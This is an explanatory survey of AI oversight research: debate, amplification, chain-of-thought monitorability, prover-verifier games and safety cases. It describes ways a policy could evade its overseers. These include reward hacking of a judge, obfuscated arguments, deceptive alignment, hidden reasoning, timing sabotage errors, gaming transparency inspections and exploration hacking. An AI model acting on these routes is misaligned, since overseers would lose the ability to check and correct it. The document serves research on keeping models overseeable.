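OpenAI already had early evidence on the main disagreement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced OpenAI's researchers they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before answering. Companies released them from late 2024 on, and their success showed that end-to-end optimization matters, as Habryka had guessed and contrary to Christiano's "marginal". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with breakthroughs in reasoning, some using models that grade the reasoning and others using automatic checks.

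Christiano more accurately predicted the form the improvement would take. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes most of the reasoning advances of the past two years to models writing notes to themselves and reading them back. So the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning did widen, though Christiano had thought that models' chains of thought came almost entirely from copying human ones, with little contribution from reinforcement learning.

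The steps also stayed readable, at least at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor through their chains of thought. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make them meaningfully harder to monitor. But Christiano had predicted only superficial readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that each line of a chain of thought can follow sensibly from the last while the whole skips a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in. Ought's standard of completeness would rule out such gaps.

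Habryka's prediction about hidden reasoning looked weak for a while. One later commenter called it largely falsified, because models struggled to chain even two facts without writing anything down. A reply in the same thread argued that models need visible reasoning only for problems at the edge of their ability and can easily internalize the rest. The results from 2026 fit the reply better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without written work. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute, reports that many of the properties that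 let people monitor these systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

Hidden reasoning has grown partly because of ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing, as can models with certain architectural changes. Astra may have such a change. Hashim describes a press report that it passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it compute more between written words. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra must still write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. Christiano had allowed for some of this, expecting written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty because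 a better model can answer more of them immediately.

His prediction about decomposition, which he gave even odds, is harder to score. Of the planner and subgoal experiments described earlier, one found a clear gain and another found a gain that depended on the model. Neither looks like a general improvement on the scale of chain of thought.

Researchers can now measure the competitiveness penalty. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation on every query. The penalty may not be fixed. *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning* proposes letting a model stop partway through its layers, which saves computation and leaves less room for unwritten reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward chains of thought that carry more information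 about the model's answer, which restored some monitorability in models that had lost it. But a chain of thought can help a reader predict an answer without containing everything that produced it.

### What moving the tree to the overseer gives up

This history is strong evidence against Ought's strict version, in which nobody optimizes across the steps. A developer who followed it would have gone without the reinforcement learning that made reasoning models competitive. The history is weaker evidence against a looser version that accepts readable but imperfect reasoning. It provides no direct evidence that decomposed overseers work, and it gives people a reason to use them mainly by showing how much they would give up with the alternative.

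In the same 2023 discussion, Christiano had recommended using chain of thought and decomposition to improve performance, then distilling the result back into the model. For the distillation, he preferred what he called process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation of it, perhaps after a debate or with help from other models, and never on the results of carrying it out. He guessed that, compared with imitation, this might cut the probability of a fatal loss of competitiveness by 30%. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea later became known as MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

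Using decomposed evaluation only in training keeps one of the protections Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted. An adviser graded on its plans in advance gains nothing by falsifying next year's accounts, though it can still gain by misleading the grader. The approach loses the other protection, and a commenter on Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk described that loss as a circle in which researchers write reasoning out in small steps because final answers alone teach it poorly, then train the fast model on final answers anyway.

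The argument is not completely circular, because the tree can supply answers or grades that no single person could have given, but these don't show how the fast model reaches its own conclusions. If a deployed tree recommends a disastrous climate policy, an investigator can look for the step that went wrong, and every step had to be one that people would accept. With a fast model, the investigator would have only its report, any reasoning it wrote down, and a record of high scores on other questions.

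## The objection that a stronger model outruns its overseer

High scores are only as reliable as the judgment behind them. As the policy improves, its reports will draw on knowledge that the overseer lacks, and the overseer may keep giving high scores without being able to tell whether the reports deserve them. Pessimists expect this capability gap between what the policy can do and what the overseer can reliably judge to keep growing. They doubt that splitting the evaluation into small questions will close it.

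### Splitting a problem and checking its solution

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano's plan to build capable systems out of many weaker ones. He worried, among other things, that a system made of aligned parts might not be aligned. People who each follow simple written rules could together carry out a computation that none of them understands, and it could pursue goals that none of them shares.

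Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on that inference. He thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures, and he hoped to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without adding new pressures, and repeat. Each new model would then be only slightly more capable than the aligned system that helped to train it. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned system with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody is likely to have the first one. Any learning algorithm powerful enough to produce even a dim aligned model might already produce models with hidden aims. Even a perfect overseer wouldn't remove that danger, because it comes from how the policy learns.

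The alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked decomposition in 2022, in what he admitted was a one-sided rant. He compared a tree of people answering one another's subquestions to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organizations still work badly because coordination is scarce and most intellectual problems don't split cleanly. He pointed to an early Ought experiment with programming puzzles, in which each participant worked for a few minutes, left notes in a shared document and passed it on. One participant told him that people spent their time catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. An engineer who shared Wentworth's doubts added that the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which a team will miss if nobody on it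 understands both lasers and algorithms.

Before anyone had tried the relay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that one puzzle would take the group more than fifty times as long as it would take him. But he thought copies of a single model would coordinate much better than a group of people, partly because developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, someone should test it on people first.

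Wentworth's evidence mostly supports the claim that hard problems don't split into small pieces. This counts heavily against using a tree in the deployed product or to write training answers. It counts much less against an overseer that only evaluates, because that overseer relies on someone being able to check a finished solution in small pieces. The participant who solved the puzzle alone was, in effect, an end-to-end policy, and the others could still have checked the resulting program line by line.

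Two of Wentworth's arguments do apply to evaluation. A business owner who knows no law can't easily tell whether a lawyer's draft contract does what the business needs, even if the lawyer is well-meaning and answers every question. Wentworth also expects a large tree of helpers to select for persuasive messages. If helpers near the bottom sometimes return a false but alarming answer, the answers people find hardest to ignore will travel furthest up the tree, even if everyone means well.

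But the overseer can improve along with the policy. In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described training one model as both planner and overseer. The two would see the same data and share the same network, so whatever helped the planner produce a dangerous plan should also help the overseer recognize it. Christiano's research dealt with the exception, in which the planner has implicit knowledge of a plan's consequences that the overseer doesn't use.

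### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an overseer that knows as much as the policy can fail. Beth Barnes and Christiano found this in 2020 while testing debate, a training method in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides. In their tests, people played all the parts and argued about physics problems. One debater split a claim into subclaims, the debaters chose one to dispute, and they repeated this until the judge could settle a single small point. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

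*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number x that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The smaller factor must lie below the square root of x, so the debater divides the numbers up to that point into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but can't say which without finding the factor.

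Suppose the judge had some way to check individual claims, and thought at first that the argument was as likely to be sound as not. The judge checks 100 claims at random and finds all of them true. A sound argument would always pass this test, and the flawed one would pass it 90% of the time. The probability that the argument is flawed therefore falls from 50% to

0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 47%.

The judge would have to check about 950 of the 1,000 claims to bring it below 5%.

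A judge might simply learn to distrust arguments that list a thousand ranges. But Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe that works for any false claim. To defend a claim X, the debater picks some proposition B that could equally well be true or false, and makes two new claims:

1. If B is true, then X is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then X is true.

Logicians count "if B, then X" as false only when B is true and X is false. On that reading, both new claims are true whenever X is true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false: claim 1 if B is true, and claim 2 if B is false. The debater then splits each new claim the same way, using a new proposition each time. Ten rounds turn one false claim into 1,024, only one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The physics debaters were less formal and relied on plausible-sounding subclaims that nobody present could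 settle.

The honest debater can object that the whole argument looks suspicious, but the reason may be something like "I have solved many problems of this kind, and this approach usually goes wrong," which a judge without that experience can't check. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

Amplification has the same problem even though nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose H wants to know whether a number is prime and asks copies of X whether each of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. X can't find the factor, so its best guess is "no" every time, which is right for 999 of the ranges. H combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and X learns to give that answer. Barnes noted that unless people unpack the whole tree, they can't always tell it from one that splits the question well and gets the right answer. An evaluation tree is vulnerable too. If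 a climate report's conclusion depends on 1,000 estimates all being right, the report can pass almost every check and still be wrong, and training on those checks would reward it.

One solution is to make the policy write out its whole argument in terms the judge can follow, so that a critic can search it for an unsupported step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed an earlier debate protocol that works this way. The approach works, but for a large change to a program, the policy would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Debate had seemed attractive because it was expected to make such documentation unnecessary.

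### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach a question the judge can answer. The further off the estimate was, the larger the prover's reward.

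In the example about prime numbers, an honest estimator can say that x is not prime and give each range a 0.1% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will almost certainly pick a range without one, where the estimate is wrong by only a thousandth. Splitting that range further makes the errors even smaller. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, and the estimator wins without finding the factor.

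Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy a dishonest prover adopts, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings low without needing vastly more computing power. The result holds only if each claim splits into a few subclaims. Their bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick. Suppose a correct argument needs 1,000 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. The estimator claims that one is false, but that it could be any of them. Each estimate is off by only 0.1%, so the honest prover can barely show an error in any one of them, but together the estimates reverse the conclusion.

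The protocol therefore works for a true claim only if the prover can find a stable decomposition, one in which small errors in the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every such ε and however the errors are combined,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

For the chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because an error probability of 0.1% per step can be enough to overturn the conclusion every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether most studies find that a drug works. If two thirds of the studies say it does, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the majority. So errors can overturn the conclusion every time only if each favorable study has at least a 1/4 probability of being wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. A climate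 report that draws on many studies might be similarly stable, provided the studies don't all repeat the same mistake.

When no stable decomposition exists, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, but an honest prover may lose while defending a true one. This is a sensible way for an overseer to fail, though some good reports would earn no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims, which tend to depend on every step, to an automatic proof checker instead. Three researchers who later became co-authors found an error in the first version of the theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

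*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and one of the original authors, simplifies the protocol. The prover marks each subclaim as true or false. The opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to examine next. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the studies support a conclusion, when in fact most do not. A random pick among the supposedly favorable studies then has at least a 25% chance of finding a misreported one. If the prover says that 50 studies out of 99 are favorable, a single misreported study could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The opponent can instead win by showing that the conclusion is this sensitive.

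If the argument has d levels and the sensitivity at each level is at most ρ, a single run exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least one run in 64. A full tree with 99 subclaims per level would have about 970,000 questions at the bottom. The guarantee covers each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

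Li and colleagues also prove that, for a tree with this sensitivity, no protocol that treats the human as a black box that answers questions can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ human judgments. When an argument needs every step to hold, ρ is the number of steps, so the judge has to check essentially the whole tree. The pessimists are therefore right about such arguments, unless an automatic checker can take over or researchers find a way to use more than people's answers.

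The amount the judge has to read is less of an obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about any calculation by inspecting at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript, where s is the size of a circuit that performs the calculation. For a circuit with a billion components, that is about 33 bits. But the debaters still have to direct the judge to the right bits, and obfuscated arguments make that harder.

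### Training the policy to write checkable answers

Developers can train the policy to write answers that are easier to check, instead of making the overseer better at checking. In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes solutions, and a weaker model called the verifier estimates whether they are correct. The prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, so that the verifier learns to resist convincing mistakes. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting all of the prover's correct solutions, and nobody can get it to accept a solution with a wrong answer.

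Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), their training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved only 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax, and few developers would accept it in a commercial product.

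Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by first training a solver to get the right answer, then training a translator to turn its solution into one that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover that they trained in roughly the original way was right only 22.3% of the time, though they note that this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

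The translator has to preserve only the solver's final answer, so the solution it writes may bear little relation to how the solver reached that answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, but a tidy justification for a climate report can leave out the consideration that decided the ranking. The training also relies on known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong. A developer with no answer key for climate reports would have to hope that training on mathematics carries over to them.

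### Measuring the gap

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed comparing how well a model produces answers, detects flawed ones, and explains the flaws. If a model detects flaws that it can't explain, a person who relies on its explanations won't learn about them. The critiques in their experiments helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But the measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that never appeared in their critiques, much like the planner's unused knowledge in Christiano's account.

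*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and model widens. Models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini." In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge must pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for hidden behavior, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

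The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between models' answers, and separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once it plays as well as possible. The slope shows how much extra general ability helps each side.

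| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The success rates already account for Christiano's idea of closing a large gap in small steps, because Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall result. In nested oversight, as in recursive reward modeling, each newly trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and a single failed step breaks the chain. Small steps helped in games that favored the Guard, but when the Houdini had the advantage at equal ability, a single step was usually best. Even the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks,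 because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time.

The estimates are bleak, but they are at best a rough guide to training with a decomposed overseer. The Houdinis behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The Guards didn't split their evaluations into trees, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts.

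Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a weaker judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. They used competition-style mathematics problems so they could measure the policy's true accuracy, but kept the correct answers out of its training. With the judge alone, the judge's scores kept rising while the policy's solutions got worse. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and didn't fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training on the correct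 answers.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which probably matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the policy reply to the critic made up for this.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A 150-word limit may leave enough room to point out an arithmetic error, but it would seriously handicap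 a critic trying to explain what is wrong with a forty-page report.

Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote after the debate raised accuracy to 65.3%.

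When models were the judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop may have been due to chance. An overseer that grades a million reports would have to leave nearly all the judgments to models, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a format that helps people may not help the models that replace them.

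## Whether alignment survives training into the fast model

Suppose the slow overseer can reliably tell a good climate report from a bad one, even when a stronger model wrote it. The customer still uses only the policy, which may not have learned what made the overseer trustworthy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. A training objective has outer alignment if people would be happy with a model that pursued it. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. A trustworthy overseer helps mainly with outer alignment.

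### Copies that lose what mattered

A robot that learns to pick up a glass by copying a person might keep its hand within a centimeter of the person's path, then close it a centimeter short of the glass. It would score very well on most measures of similarity, but it wouldn't pick up the glass. Arbital's block-stacking robot had a more extreme version of the same problem, because it matched a person best by always failing.

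One reader of the block-stacking example suggested the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one pattern of behavior would have to change to become another. Stacking the blocks in ten seconds could then count as closer to stacking them in three than to knocking them over. But the reader recognized that there may be no good measure like this for written answers. For example, "One study supports this figure" and "No study supports this figure" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

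Christiano explained that he had mostly been thinking of models that imitate an amplified agent. Each round of amplification gives the policy a more capable target, so its network will eventually be too small to match it. The policy may then lose the behavior that made the target trustworthy. Suppose the amplified overseer declines to rank climate interventions on 2% of questions because the evidence is too thin. A policy that always gives a ranking could match the overseer on the other 98%, but it would never indicate that the evidence was too thin.

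Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another post from Christiano's blog, proposes that the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. The person, Hugh, and the machine, Arthur, both attempt the task, and another model, Eva, guesses who made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while always completing the task. If they were stacking blocks, Eva would soon learn that any stack finished in three seconds is Hugh's, so Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then match him by succeeding. An amplified overseer could similarly write a shorter climate report, with only as many figures as the policy can check.

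Nothing in this game rewards Arthur for results in the world, so Hugh does all the planning toward a result. But Arthur learns only what both players can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh has to understand what gives him away.

Small losses could also build up over many rounds. If each round preserved a good property on 99% of the questions where it had held before, the property would hold on only about 37% of the original questions after 100 rounds. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, addresses this objection. In its account, imitation mainly gets each new agent started, and most of the alignment comes from reinforcement learning, with the amplified agent helping to set the reward. The aim is also to preserve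 corrigibility, a readiness to check with the overseer and accept correction, rather than every detail of what people value. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible, so errors would shrink from round to round. He accepted that this might be wrong, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

### Answers that fool the overseer by accident

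Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of near copies, since it rewards the robot for a glass in its hand. But it will also reward any answer that the overseer wrongly likes. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the goal as finding the answer X to a question Y that gets the most approval when an amplified overseer is asked "How good is answer X to Y?" A simple algorithm called REINFORCE works toward this by sampling an answer and changing the policy's weights θ by

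Δθ = α (R − R̄) ∇ log p(X),

where R is the overseer's score for X, R̄ is the average score, p(X) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and α sets the size of the step. Answers that score above average become more likely, whatever the reason for the score.

In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what happens if the overseer has a flaw. He argued that the policy will eventually stumble on an answer that exploits it, and training will make that answer more likely until the policy gives it most of the time. Even if only one answer in a million exploits the flaw, a million training episodes have a 63% chance of including at least one.

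A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in its overseer without intending to. Dai gave the example of someone who protects a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. The person tries many things, and one of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack. This looks like a success, so the person does more of it. Similarly, a policy might follow an innocent line of thought that triggers a flaw in the overseer. An overseer that searched the policy's reasoning for a plan to deceive would find nothing, because the training algorithm pushed the policy toward the flaw.

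Evan Hubinger, who wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, agreed with Dai that this was a real concern. His main reply was that training changes a model slowly and continuously. If an attack on the overseer takes at least r steps to develop, an amplified copy of an early model can inspect the next r versions, find where things started to go wrong, and retrain from just before that point. With binary search, it would need only about ten inspections to search a thousand versions. Hubinger added that the overseer can reject any model it isn't sure about, so an attack would have to make the overseer confident of something false.

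Dai answered that even a dumb training process will find every possible attack if it has enough computing power. He also doubted that training would stay smooth, because a future algorithm might detect where a series of small improvements was heading and jump straight there. When he asked what looking for attacks would involve, Hubinger said this was still a very open question.

Hubinger and Dai also had different plans in mind. Hubinger assumed that the policy would learn its answers by imitation, with oversight as a separate signal. Dai was thinking of Ought's factored evaluation, in which reinforcement learning would train the answers too, and the policy could exploit any flaw in the evaluation. If the reward were built from hundreds of small claim checks, any of them could contain such a flaw. Hubinger mostly agreed that this was harder, and was more skeptical than Christiano about giving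 up imitation.

Dai's argument is stronger when the overseer stays the same. Smooth training helps only if somebody can recognize a bad answer while it is still rare. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a judge alone, the judge's scores kept rising as the solutions got worse, and more frequent inspections by the same judge would not have helped. Hubinger's proposal requires an inspector with information that the original overseer missed.

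### High scores for the wrong reasons

Even an overseer that makes no mistakes in training can give perfect scores to a policy that has learned the wrong thing. For example, the policy might have learned to repeat the most-cited review article on each topic, because those reviews were right on every topic in training. It would then give a wrong answer when a customer asked about a topic whose most-cited review is out of date.

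Researchers call a policy pseudo-aligned when it performs well in training but pursues something other than the objective. In a more worrying variant, deceptive alignment, the policy has its own aim, understands that people are training it, and writes good reports so that training won't change that aim. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suggests that people inspecting a finished model could plausibly catch a policy that relies on a review article, but would be unlikely to catch a deceptive one, because it would actively try to trick their tools.

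In discussions of Dai's argument, one participant imagined a policy that searches for plans serving a malicious goal and outputs one that also looks good to the overseer. Dai replied that a similar policy that gave the goal slightly less weight would please the overseer slightly more, so further training should gradually remove the malice. The other participant agreed in theory but said that in practice reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. And if the malicious policy already gets perfect scores, a less malicious one can't score higher, so training wouldn't favor it.

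Researchers disagree about how far these worries extend to imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one from deceptive alignment, and argue that all six fail. Their reasoning concerns models that imitate people, so it is less reassuring about a policy trained for an overseer's approval.

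Imitation may lose bad properties as well as good ones. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a model that only predicts what a scheming AI would do. The predicted schemer would have no direct control over the model's internal activations, and it might not be able to control how the model generalizes when developers train the model to behave differently elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks experiments could test this to some extent.

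### Inspection by an amplified copy

One proposed fix is to have the amplified model inspect the fast model as well as teach it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which a human with access to the fast model M, together called Amp(M), checks M for deceptive or catastrophic behavior every time M gets a new target to imitate. The human uses transparency tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a network, and inputs designed to provoke failures.

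This assumes that the inspector remains stronger than the policy. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back, so each new policy should be stronger than the last but much weaker than the amplified version of the last. Hubinger notes that the policy could still end up stronger than the models it imitated if it learns to compress their work, which it must do for the method to be practical. Even a stronger inspector may miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. The inspections must also begin early, because a policy that is already deceptive may start to hide the evidence.

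Hubinger suggests that the inspector could instead verify a simpler property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia. A myopic policy chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a tree of people would say, and ignores the answer's consequences.

Thorough inspections are expensive, so *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* proposes carrying them out at random and punishing any subversion very harshly, much as a tax authority does with audits. Suppose a deception gains the policy g if it succeeds and costs it L if an audit exposes it. An audit happens with probability q and catches a deception with probability d. Deceiving doesn't pay as long as

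qdL > (1 − qd)g.

If the overseer audits one report in 10,000 and always catches deception in the reports it audits, the penalty has to be about 10,000 times the gain from deceiving. If it catches half, the penalty has to be about 20,000 times the gain, and if it can't recognize the deception at all, no penalty is enough.

The tax analogy also assumes that the policy knows about the audits and is deterred by them, but ordinary training responds only to penalties that occur. A million training episodes at this rate would include 100 audits. If the policy deceived the overseer in one report in a thousand, those audits would most likely include no deceptive reports, and training would never penalize the deception. The auditor also needs an understandable explanation of the policy's actions. Christiano considered producing such explanations a major open problem, and it was the part of the plan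 he was working on most when the FAQ appeared.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Instead of inspecting the policy from time to time, developers can make the inspection part of the training objective. Hubinger's version trains M on two things at once:

loss = distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s + λ × P(catastrophe),

where P(catastrophe) is Amp(M)'s estimate of how likely M is to do something catastrophic, and λ sets how much that estimate counts.

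In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for an input that makes the model misbehave, then train the model to behave well on it. This fails when nobody can produce the input. For example, a model might write honest reports until it sees convincing proof that training has ended, and developers may be unable to fake such proof. In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer only has to describe a kind of situation and judge how likely the model is to misbehave in it. If the overseer can see that part of the network checks for proof that training has ended, and that dishonest behavior depends on the result, it can penalize the model without triggering the behavior.

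The method therefore depends heavily on transparency tools that keep working after long training against them. Dai's argument applies here too, since training can reduce P(catastrophe) either by making the policy safer or by making its dangerous parts harder to see. In their exchange, Hubinger considered using the inspection only as a pass-or-fail condition, which would reduce the training pressure to game it. He preferred to keep it in the loss because he expected transparency to be hard enough to achieve that it would need strong training pressure. He also thought many models with aims of their own would try to game the inspection anyway.

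Running the inspection at every training step would probably take too many resources. Hubinger suggested training an approximation that needs fewer, to use between real inspections. The policy would then train mostly against a learned model of the inspector, which may have its own mistakes that the policy could exploit.

### Training that continues after release

Another option is to keep training the policy while people use it, so that new situations become training data. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a safety case sketch around this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

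The use in this case is AI research inside an AI company. An agent works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. Debates evaluate each of the agent's actions, and training keeps updating the agent with the same reward as before release. Another version of the model, trained as a checker, debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. The argument that this is safe makes four claims:

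1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising above ε during use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The last two claims hold only if the stakes are low. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, and n the number of decisions between updates. The agent can do at most nD of harm before the next update, and the stakes are low if nD is small compared with everything at risk. A wrong figure in a draft paper is low-stakes, but an order to open a dam is not. If one bad decision can cause a disaster, retraining comes too late, and developers need some other assurance that the agent isn't behaving well only because it is still in training.

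A small error rate is less reassuring if the agent can choose when to make its errors. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions. If errors were independent, only about 0.4% of runs would contain five or more errors. But an agent that made no errors in 999 runs and took only bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate. UK AISI assumes that each error is as harmful as possible, and relies on resetting the data center to keep runs from coordinating. It acknowledges that runs might coordinate without communicating, since they come from the same underlying system.

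The first claim has the largest gap. A debater might avoid trying a strategy that would score well, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule it out reliably. The team concludes that nobody could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, though it thinks "the policy is passing up reward" is easier to define and measure than "the policy is scheming."

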